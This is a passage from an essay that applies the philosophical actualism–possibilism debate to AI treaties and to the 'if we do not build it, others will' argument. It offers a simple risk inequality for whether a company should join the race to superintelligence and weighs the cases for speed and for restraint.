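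Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). On their view, she ought to decline, and she also ought to agree and then write.

That sounds contradictory, since nobody can both say no and say yes. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer. The reason for saying no is that Procrastinate would not write. If Procrastinate did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, so it is still possible to do everything one ought. Another post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes their point that the right set of options depends on the exact question being asked.

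An AI treaty has the same structure. Signing it and keeping it is best, having no treaty is worse, and signing one that collapses may be worst because of the overhang. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the treaty holds and 50% without one, the figures used earlier for Plan A, and 60% (an invented figure) if it collapses. Actualists would say that a government certain to break the treaty should refuse to sign, while possibilists would say it should sign. The dispute matters less for real governments, which are uncertain whether they would keep it. Signing lowers the expected risk if the chance of keeping the treaty is above 22%. With the 72% chance of lasting ten years calculated earlier, the expected risk is about 28%.

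The philosophers Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets agents avoid obligations, as when Procrastinate escapes the duty to help because she is unreliable. Similarly, a government could cite its own habit of abandoning agreements as a reason never to make one. Its prediction that it would abandon a new agreement might be accurate and still be a poor excuse, because the government could change the habit.

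### "If we do not build it, others will"

How strong an argument this sentence makes depends on who "we" are, though people often use it as if it settled what everyone should do. Possibilism asks for the best course of action that the agent itself can take, so even a possibilist company has to take its rivals' likely behaviour into account. If "we" means humanity as a whole, there is no one else, and the sentence is only a prediction that humanity will do something it could avoid, which is Procrastinate's excuse. But humanity has no single decision-maker, so knowing what it ought to do doesn't settle how any particular company should act.

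For one company, a small calculation is more useful than the slogan. Let *p* be the risk if the company builds superintelligence first, *r* the risk if a rival does, and *q* the chance that a rival will build it if the company stops. If the first launch settles the matter, taking part lowers the total risk only when

*p* < *q* × *r*.

With *r* at 20% and *q* at 90%, the company's own risk has to be below 18%. If its decision to stop helped persuade others to do the same, and *q* fell to 50%, its risk would have to be below 10%, so it would have to be much more careful than its rivals to justify taking part. If its presence also brought the launch forward by two years, that would add about two points to *p*, by McAleese's guess.

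Amodei has long defended Anthropic with a version of this reasoning. He says that a careful company can lower the whole industry's risk by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This would lower *r* as well as *p*. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. His evidence is his own account of recruiting, and nobody has compared the effect of the example with the effect of the acceleration.

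*q* also depends partly on what "we" do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they call that certainty implausible and note that a state can influence its opponent. The United States can do so more easily than one company, because it can regulate all its developers and offer China matching rules. If the two countries acted together, *q* would depend mainly on whether they could keep chips from everyone else.

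### What each side can still claim

Defenders of speed can still argue that permanent abstention leaves humanity exposed, that ventilation and hotlines will not stop ageing or unforeseen dangers, and that one company's withdrawal may change little. Their case is stronger if only people now alive count.

Advocates of restraint can say that several protections are available now and need neither frontier AI nor a rival's consent. Anyone who cites nuclear war and pandemics as reasons to hurry also has reason to support hotlines, DNA screening and clean air. Advocates of restraint have more trouble with the long delays that often come out best in their own calculations, because those delays would have to outlast several governments.
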